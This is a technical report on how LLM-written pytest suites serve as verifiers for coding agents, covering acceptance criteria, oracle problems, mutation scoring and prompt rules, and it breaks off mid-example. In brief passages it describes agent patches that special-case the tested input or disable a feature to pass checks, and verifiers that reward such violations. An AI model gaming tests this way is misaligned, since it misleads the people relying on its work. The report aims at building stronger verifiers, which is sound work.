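# Using LLM-generated pytest suites to judge the work of coding agents

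## What a test suite must do to serve as a judge

An LLM-generated pytest suite is a file of automated checks that a large language model (LLM) writes for pytest, a testing tool for Python. People use these suites to decide whether a coding agent, itself an AI system, has done a programming task. Someone first writes down what the finished work must do, and a model turns those requirements into tests. The tests are then run on the agent's work, and their results serve as the verdict. For example, *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded agents on 980 programming requirements in this way.

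A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, a program that lets the model act on a computer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) says that a typical harness gives the model a command shell, file editing and sometimes a web browser, and keeps calling it until it signals that it has finished or runs out of steps. The agent starts with a task and an environment, and it changes the environment, usually by creating or editing files. Anthropic describes how unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single behaviours, can then grade the result.

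In this report, an acceptance criterion is a plain-language statement of an observable condition that finished work must meet. A candidate is one agent's attempt at the task. A verifier is a program that takes a candidate and returns either pass or fail, or a pass ratio, which is the share of tests the candidate passes. The test writer is the model or agent that writes the suite, not the agent being judged. A reference implementation is a solution that people take as correct and use to write or check tests. A valid alternative is a solution that differs from the reference implementation but still meets every acceptance criterion.

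Benchmarks use these verdicts to rank agents. Model developers use them in training, where a pass earns a reward or admits an attempt to the training data. An incorrect verifier can therefore reward the same violation repeatedly, as Yin, Chen and colleagues point out in *VerifierBench* (2026). Software teams can also use a suite to decide whether to accept a patch, a proposed change to existing code.

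People choose tests over model graders because a test runs the program, and anyone can rerun the same file and see which line failed. A fixed model grader's errors can also vary with the agent being graded. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared three fixed graders with test outcomes on 250 software issues and found that they accepted patches that failed the tests more often when a more capable agent had written them.

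### How pytest reaches a verdict

Suppose the task is to write a function, `to_seconds`, with two acceptance criteria. Texts such as "1h30m" and "45m" must come back as a number of seconds, and an empty text must raise a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unusable value. A test writer might produce this:

```python
def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert to_seconds("1h30m") == 5400

def test_empty_text():
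    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="empty input"):
        to_seconds("")
```

pytest searches a folder for files with names like `test_durations.py`, collects the functions whose names begin with `test_`, and runs each one. The `assert` statement raises an error if the condition after it is false, and a test passes if it reaches its end without an error. pytest's *Get Started* also introduces `pytest.raises`, which passes only if the code inside it fails with the named error. Both functions above run the candidate's code and look at what it does, as a behavioural test must. A line such as `assert "ValueError" in source_code` would be a keyword-level test: it passes when certain words or patterns are present in code, files or output, whatever the program does.

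When a run ends, pytest returns an exit code to the program that called it. Code 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed, 2 that the run was interrupted, 3 that an internal error occurred, 4 that the command was used incorrectly, and 5 that pytest found no tests. Pytest's *Exit codes* lists only these codes for version 9.0, and the latest documentation adds code 6 for too many warnings.

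Code 0 does not prove that every test passed, because tests can also be skipped or expected to fail. A skipped test does not run, typically because it needs another operating system or a missing database. A test's author can also mark it as an expected failure (xfail), perhaps because of a known bug, and if it passes anyway pytest records an unexpected pass (xpass). By default none of these outcomes fails the suite, according to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests that cannot succeed*. pytest also has a command, `importorskip`, that skips tests when a module is missing. In a verifier, that command could cause tests to be skipped instead of failed when an agent has not written the module. Yin and colleagues removed 35 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, from their collection because the program that read its test output counted skipped tests as passes.

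Skips suit pytest's usual users, developers testing their own code. They know the one program their suite tests. When a test fails after a change, somebody reads the report and decides whether the code or the test is at fault, so the test can safely depend on details that users were never promised. A verifier has to judge programs its writer has never seen, and often nobody reads the report. Yin and colleagues observe that an agent needs only one valid solution, while the verifier must accept every valid solution and still reject the invalid ones. Some invalid solutions will evade the problem. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes patches that stop a crash by disabling the feature or by treating the one input in the test as a special case.

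SWE-bench is a benchmark that uses developers' tests to judge whether agents have resolved real issues from open-source Python projects. One issue reports that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores an argument called `copy`. The test that came with the developers' fix passes only if the program issues a deprecation warning with specific wording. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the developers chose the wording in a discussion the agent cannot see. The test was adequate for confirming the developers' chosen fix, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concludes that the task is nearly impossible for an agent.

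### The same verdict every time

Descriptions of test-based verifiers often call them deterministic. The word means that the same candidate gets the same verdict on every run. It carries no promise that the verdict is right, and the first example in pytest's own documentation makes the gap easy to see. The function there adds one to its argument, and the test reads:

```python
assert func(3) == 5
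```

An example test in the pytest documentation asserts that `func(3) == 5`. Since `func(3)` returns 4, the test always fails, which is deliberate because the example is meant to show a failure report. But if the acceptance criterion were "returns its argument plus one", the test would consistently reject every correct program and accept an incorrect one that adds two.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of work since 1978, distinguishes soundness from completeness. It defines a test oracle as a rule that decides whether some behaviour of a program is acceptable. A deterministic oracle returns true or false, and a probabilistic one returns a number between 0 and 1. An oracle's correctness is defined only by comparison with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Let D(a) mean that the real oracle accepts behaviour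 a, and G(a) that the ground truth does. The real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). In general a test oracle cannot be both. Li accordingly treats test outcomes as "reference standards, not ground truth", even while using them to expose the errors of model graders.

Repeatability also takes some work. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues) excluded 311 of 2,294 tasks because the developers' own fix did not run cleanly or did not reliably pass its tests. In one project, web requests sometimes returned a server error although nobody had changed the related code. The effect can be small. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) repeated 1,929 evaluations from an archive of self-modifying agents. Rebuilding the software environments changed 16 of the majority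 verdicts (0.83%) but not which agent came out best. Reruns expose this kind of instability, but they cannot expose a wrong expected value, such as the 5 in `func(3) == 5`.

### Where the expected result comes from

An assertion compares the code's output with an expected value, and software testers call the difficulty of obtaining that value the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that recognises leap years. A tester can easily run the function on the year 1900 and record the answer, but must know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400 to tell whether "false" is correct.

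A test writer that works from acceptance criteria must infer the expected results from prose. If the criteria state the rule about century years, then `assert is_leap_year(1900) is False` rests on the specification. If they say only "returns true for leap years", the same line rests on what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict's source of authority, meaning what one would cite if somebody disputed it, limits how far the verdict can be trusted. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. Their ranking of sources is conceptual and does not measure error. What the model learned in training may be enough for leap years, but it will not be enough for one company's refund policy, where the model has only the wording of the criteria and a guess about what their author meant.

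Older test generators avoided the problem by recording what a program currently does and asserting that. This catches later changes, but it assumes that the code is correct, which is what a verifier has to find out. LLM-generated tests can have the same flaw. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which assertions written by LLMs tended to capture a program's actual behaviour instead of its intended behaviour.

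*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) removed that temptation by asking five models for code that computes the expected result without showing them the program. The researchers wrote a requirement in business language for each of ten real bugs in a Java library. On average, the best model agreed with the researchers' own reading of the requirement in 89% of cases and the weakest in 66%. Clear wording did not guarantee success. On a requirement about whitespace, which a model had rated as almost free of ambiguity, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1 when measured against the actual program. All five models scored perfectly on a requirement about time zones, even though it was rated four out of five for ambiguity. The sample is small, and the percentages will have dated because the models are well behind those of late 2026, but the result is still a reason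 not to judge a criterion by how clearly it reads.

### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can be wrong in two directions. A false acceptance passes a candidate that breaks a criterion, and a false rejection fails a candidate that meets every criterion. The two-test suite for `to_seconds` commits both. Ten imagined candidates show how:

| Candidates | What they do | Meet every criterion? | Verdict | Outcome |
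|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Correct, with "empty input" in the error message | Yes | Pass | Correct acceptance |
| 5–6 | Correct, with the message "no duration given" | Yes | Fail | False rejection |
| 7 | Like 1–4, but ignores the hours | No | Fail | Correct rejection |
| 8 | Like 1–4, but returns 0 for an empty text | No | Fail | Correct rejection |
| 9 | Crashes on every input | No | Fail | Correct rejection |
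| 10 | Like 1–4, but returns 0 for "45m" | No | Pass | False acceptance |

The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier passes, here 4 of 6, or 67%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong candidates that it fails, here 3 of 4, or 75%. A reader needs both, since a verifier that fails everything has a perfect true negative rate. Yin and colleagues add the two percentages and subtract 100, which gives 0 for any verifier that gives every candidate the same verdict and about 42 for this one. The number of passes is off by only one, at five instead of six, even though three of the ten verdicts are wrong. Pass ratios do not help either, because candidates 5, 6 and 7 each pass one of two tests and only candidate 7 is faulty.

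A suite is discriminative if it passes correct candidates and fails wrong ones, including those that look plausible. Almost any suite catches candidate 9. Candidate 10 is harder to catch, because the test writer has to think to test an input with minutes but no hours.

Researchers usually lack candidate programs already labelled correct or incorrect, so they create mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one deliberate fault each. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures a suite by its validity rate, the share of generated tests that the reference implementation passes, and its mutation score, the share of mutants that fail at least one valid test. Only valid tests count towards the mutation score because a test that failed every program would otherwise catch every mutant.

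Suppose the reference implementation of `to_seconds` uses the wording "empty input", and we create three mutants of it from the faults in candidates 7, 8 and 10. The validity rate is then 100% and the mutation score is two thirds. Neither number shows that the suite wrongly rejects candidates 5 and 6, because the reference implementation happens to use the wording that the test requires. To find that error, we need to run the suite on other valid implementations.

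### From developers' tests to tests by models

Attempts to derive tests from written requirements are older than LLMs. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, lists a 2015 system that turned nine descriptions in a restricted form of English into 246 executable tests at the network company Cisco. It also lists Specmate, a 2020 tool that used acceptance criteria at the insurer Allianz, and credits it with 56% of 604 test cases. Later work used language models to infer the expected results of tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) names TOGA, which fine-tuned a small code model to infer these results from the surrounding program, as the first such study. In 2022, CodeT used generated tests as a judge, choosing among candidate programs by running them on the tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites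 CodeT and a later finding that a model's own tests can reject correct programs.

Grading of work on whole software projects began with tests written by people. SWE-bench pairs each issue with the developers' fix and its tests. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it check that the issue is gone, while tests that pass both before and after check that nothing else has broken. The agent never sees either group, and its patch must pass both. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of these tasks, and 61.1% were flagged for tests that might unfairly fail valid solutions. A severe mark from any one of three reviewers was enough for a flag, so the figure probably overstates the problem, but these tests were written by professionals who knew the code.

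*SWT-Bench*, also from 2024, reversed the exercise by giving the agent the issue and the code and having it write the tests. A generated test reproduces the issue if it fails on the old code and passes once the developers' fix is in place. Mündler and colleagues also used such tests to filter patches by SWE-agent, an early coding agent. When they kept only the patches that passed tests SWE-agent had written itself and that had failed on the old code, the share of correct patches more than doubled. A test that passes on the old code cannot have captured the bug, but this check isn't available when tests for new software are written from acceptance criteria alone.

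*TestSuiteBench*, from October 2026, measures how well agents write test suites without it. Egashira and colleagues had agents using six recent models write complete test suites from the written specifications of 165 applications. The best agent's tests were 96% valid but caught only 55.5% of the mutants. Programs that the same agent wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. The mutants were designed to be hard to catch, and most can be detected by exactly one reference test, so the score does not mean that such a suite would accept nearly half of ordinary faulty programs.

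The researchers also let agents run the reference program while writing tests, so the agents could get the right answer for any input, but mutation scores stayed the same. The agents still did not try enough of the input combinations that would reveal a fault. In one case, the specification allowed a command to take several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. One agent's test supplied two paths and caught the fault, while another's supplied only one and missed it. These specifications were unusually good, however. The researchers had found developers' own documentation far too vague to use, and had revised the specifications until they caused fewer than 5% of failures in generated tests.

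## Writing acceptance criteria that a test can settle

Egashira and colleagues compared their detailed specifications with developers' documentation as a basis for writing tests. They took 30 applications with extensive developer documentation and had an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write test suites from each source. The mutation score was 25.5% with the specifications and 4.0% with the documentation. The agent also wrote 40% fewer tests from the documentation, and 75.4% of them were valid, compared with 86.7% from the specifications. Gaps in the documentation caused three times as many failures per test as gaps in the specifications.

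The comparison favours the detailed specifications, because a model wrote them from the reference tests and each mutant breaks something they describe. A test writer has little reason to test behaviour that the documentation never mentions, so the 4.0% reflects missing text as well as unclear text.

*RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of detail by wording each of 106 requirements for three web services in two ways. The vague version gives only the aim and the expected outcome. The precise version also lists the preconditions, the sequence of requests and the values to verify in the response. Ten models each wrote a single pytest test from each version, and their mutation scores were typically 26 to 40 points lower with the vague wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 92% on the precise requirements, while the strongest models reached only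 49% to 54% on the vague ones. Those models are now old. The precise versions are also close to test scripts in prose, so a person had already done much of the test design.

The weaker models invented functions and web addresses that did not exist. Sonnet 4.5 rarely made such errors, but it filled gaps by assuming common conventions. For example, it expected the error code 422 where the service correctly returned 400. If the criteria don't give the code, such a test rejects correct work.

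### A template with four fields

Han and colleagues had a model write the requirements in SWE-Skills-Bench to a fixed template with four fields:

- **Background** gives the context of the project.
- **Requirement** states the intended change, with its constraints and edge cases.
- **File operations** lists the files to create or modify.
- **Acceptance criteria** state the observable conditions for success.

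Somebody who reads only this document should be able to tell what to build, where to make the changes and what counts as done. The template's rules require exact file paths, so "files under src/" is too vague. The writer must also name important edge cases, validation rules and ways the program can fail. Criteria must describe outcomes, and the document must not recommend a method. The writer finishes by checking, among other things, whether the task needs any hidden knowledge.

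One task shows why paths matter in acceptance criteria. It required four workflow files, which define what GitHub runs automatically, in a folder called `ci/`. An agent put them under `.github/workflows/ci/` instead and failed 14 of 16 checks. Those failures were fair because the folder was specified in the task. If the task had been only to "add four workflows", the same 14 failures would have been false rejections.

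A test needs a path or a function name to find the agent's work, even though these may look like details of the method. It usually doesn't need to depend on which algorithm the agent chose. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a description of a feature in Amazon's coding tool, suggests checking whether a reader can name the inputs, the outputs and the condition that connects them. "The system shall authenticate users" fails this check because it has no output. Kiro's replacement is that when a user submits credentials that match a valid account, the system returns an authenticated session token.

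### Sorting the criteria of a real task

Han and colleagues print one of their tasks in full. It concerns PyTorch, a machine-learning library that stores numbers in arrays called tensors. Each tensor has a dtype, the type of number it holds. Several PyTorch operators raised a "dispatch error" when given unsigned integers, whole numbers that cannot be negative, because PyTorch had no code for those types. The agent had to make 17 operators accept `uint16`, `uint32` and `uint64`, which store such numbers in 16, 32 and 64 bits. The task has five acceptance criteria, and a test can settle some of them much better than others:

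| Criterion, shortened | What a test can settle | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The operators accept the three dtypes without dispatch errors | All of it, with 51 combinations of operator and dtype | Nothing |
| Results are correct for representative inputs | Any result that fits the dtype, such as 7 + 5 | What 3 − 5 returns, since the dtype has no negative numbers |
| The result keeps the dtype that all inputs share, unless PyTorch's existing rules require otherwise | Adding two `uint32` tensors gives a `uint32` tensor | Nothing, if the test writer knows the existing rules |
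| Zero, maximum values and boundary shifts "behave consistently" and do not crash | At most that the program keeps running | The expected results, and whether an error counts as a crash |
| Floating-point-only operators stay unchanged, and only operators with well-defined integer semantics gain support | `sqrt`, `sin` and `exp`, which the task names, work as before | Which other operators belong to either group |

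The third criterion could still lead to a test that requires the input dtype from all 17 operators. That test would reject every correct candidate, because six of the operators are comparisons, which return true or false values.

The fourth criterion needs rewriting. "Consistently" could mean the same on every run, the same for all three dtypes, or the same as for signed integers. Suppose one candidate returns 0 when it adds 1 to the largest possible value, and another stays at the largest value. Both are consistent if they do so every time. An author who wants the usual wrap-around could replace the criterion with these:

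- Adding 1 to the largest value of an unsigned dtype returns 0 in the same dtype.
- Shifting a `uint32` value left by 31 places keeps the lowest 32 bits, so 3 becomes 2147483648.
- `floor_divide` and `remainder` raise a `RuntimeError` when an unsigned divisor is zero.
- The result of shifting by the full width of the dtype or more is unspecified.

The first of these leads directly to a test:

```python
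def test_largest_uint32_plus_one_is_zero():
    largest = torch.tensor([4294967295], dtype=torch.uint32)
    one = torch.tensor([1], dtype=torch.uint32)
    result = torch.add(largest, one)
    assert result.dtype == torch.uint32
    assert result.item() == 0
```

The last criterion in the list excludes those shifts from testing, which prevents false rejections where the author has no preference. The other three are decisions about what PyTorch should do, and somebody responsible for the task has to make them, because otherwise the test writer will.

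The PyTorch task also breaks the template's rule against recommending methods, because its notes advise contributors to prefer small adapters over rewriting the underlying algorithms. A test that enforced this advice would fail a rewrite even if it returned the right numbers.

### Splitting requirements

The original fourth criterion also bundled several requirements. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents turn specifications into checks, used Claude Opus 5 to split the specifications of 30 software features into requirements that could each be violated without violating another. The model had to copy each requirement from the specification rather than infer it from the code, which keeps accidents of one implementation out of the requirements.

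The researchers then tested whether each requirement could fail on its own. For each one, the model wrote a faulty program meant to violate only that requirement, and a second model checked that the program still met the others. After this filtering, 291 requirements remained. The median feature had 7.5, and one had 41.

An author can do a rough version of this by hand: for each criterion, imagine a faulty program that violates it but meets all the others. If no such program exists, the other criteria already cover that one. If several unrelated faults would violate the criterion, it probably needs splitting. In the `to_seconds` example, one criterion covered both "1h30m" and "45m", and no test in the suite used "45m". A separate criterion for texts with minutes and no hours would have made that omission easy to see.

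Zhong and colleagues also sorted the 291 requirements by the kind of check they need. All the examples come from Python libraries and tools, and each fault is one that the researchers' model put into the code:

| Kind of check | Share | Example requirement | Fault to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return value | 49.1% | Histogram edges for whole numbers lie halfway between them | The outer edges are right, but the inner ones are off by 0.1 |
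| Input validation | 17.9% | A setting of the wrong type raises a `TypeError` | Numbers get through |
| Use of other components | 11.0% | A call to a language model uses the caller's settings, or stated defaults if there are none | The defaults replace the caller's settings |
| Declared interface | 7.9% | A title may be text or `None` | The declaration allows only text |
| Changed state | 6.2% | A new column goes before a given position in a table | It goes after that position |
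| Unchanged state | 4.8% | A method returns a copy of a plot and leaves the original alone | It returns a copy but also changes the original |
| Relation between runs | 1.7% | Equal objects have equal hash values (numbers used to look them up) | Two equal objects get different values |
| Order of calls | 0.7% | A plotting function checks for a required library before doing anything else | It checks afterwards |

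Two requirements fit none of these kinds. Claude Opus 5 assigned the labels, which matched the researchers' own on 98% of a sample of 50. The shares come from the documentation of 13 open-source Python projects, and a web shop would probably have a different mix of requirements.

A test can check about half of these requirements by calling the code and inspecting what it returns. To check that state is unchanged, a test must also inspect the original object before and after the call. To check the use of other components or the order of calls, a test usually needs a mock that records how the program used it. Such criteria constrain how the program works internally, even when this doesn't affect the result. For example, the plotting function in the last row returns the same result in either order. An author who cares only about the result should leave the order out, because a test for it will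 reject some designs that work.

### Finding gaps through failed tests

Even a careful author will miss gaps in a specification, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. To find these gaps, Egashira and colleagues had one agent write a program from the draft specification and another write a test suite from it. The researchers ran the program against the reference tests, and the new tests against the reference program and the mutants. A model then traced each failure to the agent's work, the specification or a problem in the environment, such as a missing network connection. If the specification was at fault, an agent rewrote the affected sections and the cycle repeated.

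The loop depends on assigning blame correctly, so the researchers gave the model strict rules. It had to run the reference program on the failing input before deciding. To claim that the specification contradicted the program, it had to quote the offending sentence exactly, and the system discarded the claim if the quotation did not appear in the text. If the most natural reading led to the right behaviour, the specification was not at fault, even if it never stated that behaviour outright. Without that last rule, any careless mistake by an agent could have added a sentence to the specification.

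The process also turned incidental details into requirements. The researchers found 20 specifications whose required output included the source-code location of an error, such as `src/main.rs:24:40`, which an independently written program could match only by chance. They removed these details by hand, and anyone who repairs criteria against a single reference implementation will probably have to do the same.

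New software has no reference implementation to consult. Kiro instead looks for disagreement between several readings of the same criterion. A language model translates the criterion into formal logic several times, and a reasoning program groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few meanings dominate, the tool prompts the user to choose between them. "Remove the record", for instance, could mean erasing a record or only hiding it from users. If the translations differ too widely, the criterion needs rewording. A team without such a tool could have several models write tests for the same criterion and compare the expected values. Agreement wouldn't prove the criterion is clear, though, since the models might share a convention the criterion's author never intended.

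Kiro also adds missing criteria. In its example about deleting a property from a rental platform, it expands five criteria to eight, and one of the new ones forbids deletion while the property has active leases. That rule is sensible, but a test for it would reject a candidate that implemented exactly the original criteria. Users can also let a model answer Kiro's questions for them, but then the criteria depend on the model's guesses instead of the users' decisions. A person should approve every added criterion before the test writer sees it.

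### Does Gherkin help?

Some teams write their criteria in Gherkin, a structured form of ordinary language that belongs to a practice called behaviour-driven development. "Given" introduces the starting situation, "When" the action and "Then" the expected result. Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon (2026), in *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development*, use an example about cash withdrawals, one case of which could read:

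```gherkin
Given Hamza has a balance of 198.76
When Hamza tries to withdraw 200.00
Then the bank declines the withdrawal
```

To run Gherkin scenarios, tools such as Cucumber need code, called step definitions, that connects each line to the program. Alcântara Júnior and colleagues built an agent to write this code for projects in Java, JavaScript and Ruby. The agent got 77 of 171 scenarios to run, compared with 22 for the best model without an agent. A team that wants a pytest file can avoid step definitions by giving the scenarios to the test writer and asking for ordinary tests.

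*Exploratory Study on Private GPTs for LLM-Driven Test Generation* (Jagielski, Rojas and Abel, 2025) compared tests written from plain criteria with tests written from Gherkin. For a program that prints "hello world", 15% of the files generated from the plain criterion had at least one passing test after simple repairs such as adding missing imports, compared with 97% of those generated from Gherkin. However, the plain criterion was that the program "should return hello world", but the program prints the words and returns nothing. The Gherkin version correctly mentioned standard output, so the improvement may owe more to the corrected content than to the format. In a second experiment, on a program that recognises handwritten digits, the Gherkin prompt also included instructions to import what was needed and use only resources that existed. Far more of the resulting files could run, but slightly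 fewer passed.

Models can produce the Gherkin format reliably. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to turn 107 requirements into Gherkin in two ways, and at least 99% of the scenarios had their steps in the right order. The model was less reliable at including scenarios where something goes wrong. A simple prompt produced at least one in 81% of features on average, while a more elaborate pipeline did so in 67%, although its instructions required one in every feature. Four experts rated the pipeline's output higher, including for "executability", but they judged it by reading it, without running anything.

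A scenario can follow the format and still get the requirement wrong. In one of the printed examples, the feature is supposed to let library members place holds on unavailable books, yet the book in its scenario "has available copies". Jagielski and colleagues saw a similar problem when their model wrote the Gherkin itself and added "random string data" to the digits, though nobody had requested it.

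The evidence gives no reason to convert clear criteria into Gherkin. Siddeeq and colleagues generated no tests, and Jagielski and colleagues did not check whether their tests would catch faulty programs. The keywords "Given", "When" and "Then" are still useful as a reminder to the person writing the criteria, since a criterion with nothing to put after "Then" has no expected result.

### Criteria that no test can observe

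Some criteria seem to concern only a program's internals but have testable effects. The rental platform's original criteria called for "soft deletion" in the database. Kiro's version requires a deleted record to disappear from every view for ordinary users and remain available to administrators. A test can check both requirements without relying on any details of the database.

Other criteria have no effect that a test can observe. Running PyTorch won't show whether a contributor followed the advice about small adapters, and a test can't settle "the code is easy to maintain" either. Some criteria could be tested, but not in the environment where the suite runs. Egashira and colleagues had excluded some tests, for example because they needed internet access. They found 14 specifications that still described the behaviour those tests covered, and deleted it from the text. This makes sense for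 a benchmark, where the specification exists to support the tests, but in a working project the requirement still holds.

The author should keep such a criterion, mark it "unchecked" and give the reason:

```text
Result of add(uint32, uint32) is uint32      checked by test
Small adapters preferred over rewrites       unchecked: needs code review
```

The test writer should also be told not to test the unchecked criteria. Han and colleagues' prompt for generating tests asks for coverage of every acceptance criterion, and a model following such an instruction may check that the word "adapter" appears in the source code just to have something to assert. Skipping a test doesn't replace marking a criterion as unchecked, because by default pytest still reports success when tests are skipped. The number of unchecked criteria should appear next to the verdict, so that whoever accepts the work knows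 how many still need human review.

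## Generating the pytest file step by step

Once the author has decided which criteria a test can check, a model can write the tests. Han and colleagues have the model list the testable behaviours in each acceptance criterion, pick ordinary inputs and edge cases for each behaviour, and write them as a pytest file. One prompt covers all three steps, and the model must return only code, so a reader never sees the list of behaviours behind the tests.

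Asking for that list separately may be worthwhile. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes Proptest-AI, an older tool that first asks a model to list up to five properties of a function's output in plain language, then uses a second prompt to have it write tests for them. The tool's developers tried three models with one prompt and with two, and the two best results both came from using two prompts. Even in the best result, only 42% of the tests ran and passed, but that was with GPT-4, an older model. A separate list also lets a person spot a missing behaviour before the model writes any code.

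SWE-Skills-Bench has two versions. The first, from March 2026, tested 49 skills (files of written guidance that an agent can consult) on about 565 tasks. The current version has 98 skills and 980 requirements. Both versions use the same prompt for generating tests, but anyone who quotes a result should say which version it comes from.

### The rules in the prompt

The prompt casts the model as a professional test engineer. It contains four principles, three required strategies, four prohibited patterns and three requirements for the output. Some of them overlap, and all of them leave room for error:

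| Rule | Error it should prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished | Nearly every candidate passes | The model has to imagine the plausible failures, and misses some |
| Run the code and check its results, output and side effects | A test passes without any evidence that the program works | The expected result is wrong |
| Cover every criterion | A criterion has no test | A criterion has one test, for its easiest case |
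| Check values, structures and logic, not just presence | `result is not None` passes for almost any result | The test demands an exact value that the criteria leave open |
| Parse generated files and check their meaning | Valid syntax hides wrong content | The tool that reads the file rejects it |
| Test boundaries, missing fields and expected errors | The suite tries only ordinary inputs | The model invents the result at a boundary |
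| No keyword-only assertions | The right word in the source code is enough to pass | The test runs the program but only searches its output for a word |
| No permissive checks such as `len(results) >= 1` | A single wrong result is enough to pass | The test demands a number of results that nobody specified |
| No tests that check only whether a file exists | An empty file passes | The test looks at one line of the content |
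| No assertion that a trivially incorrect output could pass | Any other weak check | Useful partial checks disappear too |
| At least ten tests, of varying difficulty | The model stops after two or three | Several tests repeat one another |
| A docstring, a short description inside the function, for each test | Nobody can tell what a failed test was for | The docstring promises more than the test checks |
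| Only executable code in the answer | Explanations end up in the file and break it | The code itself doesn't run |

After running the candidate's code, a model must still work out what the correct output should be (the oracle problem), and models seem to do this badly. In one experiment in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received a plain-language specification and inputs known to trigger a fault, and only had to supply the expected results. Their suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

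Most of the rules encourage stricter assertions, and none discourages assertions that are too strict. Taken literally, the ban on assertions that a trivially incorrect output could pass would exclude a check that a port is an integer, because 0 is an integer. That check is still useful alongside one for the value. A comparable prompt in *Terminal-Universe* (2026) tells the model that where the task leaves a detail open, it must assert only what the task states and "never invent stricter requirements". *Good Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of an invented requirement, a test that checks whether the pandas library is installed although the task never asked for it. Anyone who reuses Han and colleagues' prompt should add a rule like the one in *Terminal-Universe*.

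Requiring at least ten tests encourages near-duplicates. In a pilot study in *MIST-RL* (2026), CodeRM-8B, a small model, wrote 20 tests for each of a set of short programming problems. Typically the first five tests accounted for over 85% of the full suite's mutation score, and about 60% of the later assertions targeted parts of the program in which earlier tests had already caught every fault. A task in a real project has more behaviour to test than a short function does, so ten tests may not be too many there. But larger suites did not necessarily detect more faults in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026). The generated suites averaged between 14 and 56 test functions depending on the model, and human-written suites averaged 23. A minimum for each criterion would make more sense than one for the whole file. The model could also be required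 to name, for each additional test, a faulty program that only that test would catch.

A docstring such as "Criterion 2: a port that arrives as text comes back as an integer" lets a reader trace a failed test to its criterion and easily find criteria that have no test. It doesn't make the test stronger, so the body still needs reading. In the class-level study, model-written tests had two to three times the cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through the code) of human-written ones. A test with several paths can pass without reaching an assertion. *Veritas* (2026) bans a related practice, using `try` and `except` to suppress a failed check.

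All of these rules are instructions that the model can ignore. A short script could count the tests and find missing docstrings, but checking whether the suite is discriminative requires running it on correct and faulty programs. Han and colleagues report no experiment that removes or changes a rule, so how much each one helps is unknown. They also concede that their suites may miss required behaviour or favour particular implementations.

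### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to write a function `load_settings(path, env, overrides)` in a file called `config.py`. The file at `path` contains a JSON object, which is a set of named values. `env` is a dictionary of text values, and `overrides` is a dictionary that may contain any JSON value. The function returns a dictionary and leaves every value except the port unchanged. The task has four acceptance criteria:

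1. Each setting takes its value from `overrides` if it is there, otherwise from `env`, and otherwise from the file.
2. A port that arrives as text, from any of the three sources, comes back as an integer.
3. A missing file raises a `FileNotFoundError` whose message contains the path.
4. Two calls share no state.

The first two steps, listing behaviours and picking inputs, could give this plan:

| Criterion | Ordinary case | Edge case | Not tested, because the criteria are silent |
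|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same setting in several sources | An override of `False` | Whether the function adds default settings |
| 2 | "8080" in the file | "8080" in `env` or `overrides` | The result for a port such as "eight" |
| 3 | The file is missing | The file is missing, but `overrides` supplies a setting | The error for a file that isn't valid JSON |
| 4 | A setting from the first call must not appear in the second | The caller edits a list in the first result | Whether the result may contain the caller's own list |

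The third step turns the plan into code:

```python
import json
import pytest
from config import load_settings

def write_file(folder, values):
    path = folder / "settings.json"
    path.write_text(json.dumps(values))
    return str(path)

def test_override_beats_env_and_file(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 1: a value in overrides comes first."""
    path = write_file(tmp_path, {"region": "file"})
    result = load_settings(path, {"region": "env"}, {"region": "override"})
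    assert result["region"] == "override"

def test_env_beats_file(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 1: env beats the file, which fills the gaps."""
    path = write_file(tmp_path, {"region": "file", "name": "file"})
    result = load_settings(path, {"region": "env"}, {})
    assert result["region"] == "env"
    assert result["name"] == "file"

def test_false_override_still_wins(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 1: an override of False counts as a value."""
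    path = write_file(tmp_path, {"debug": True})
    result = load_settings(path, {}, {"debug": False})
    assert result["debug"] is False

@pytest.mark.parametrize("source", ["file", "env", "overrides"])
def test_text_port_becomes_integer(tmp_path, source):
    """Criterion 2: text from any source becomes an integer port."""
    values = {"file": {}, "env": {}, "overrides": {}}
    values[source] = {"port": "8080"}
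    path = write_file(tmp_path, values["file"])
    port = load_settings(path, values["env"], values["overrides"])["port"]
    assert isinstance(port, int)
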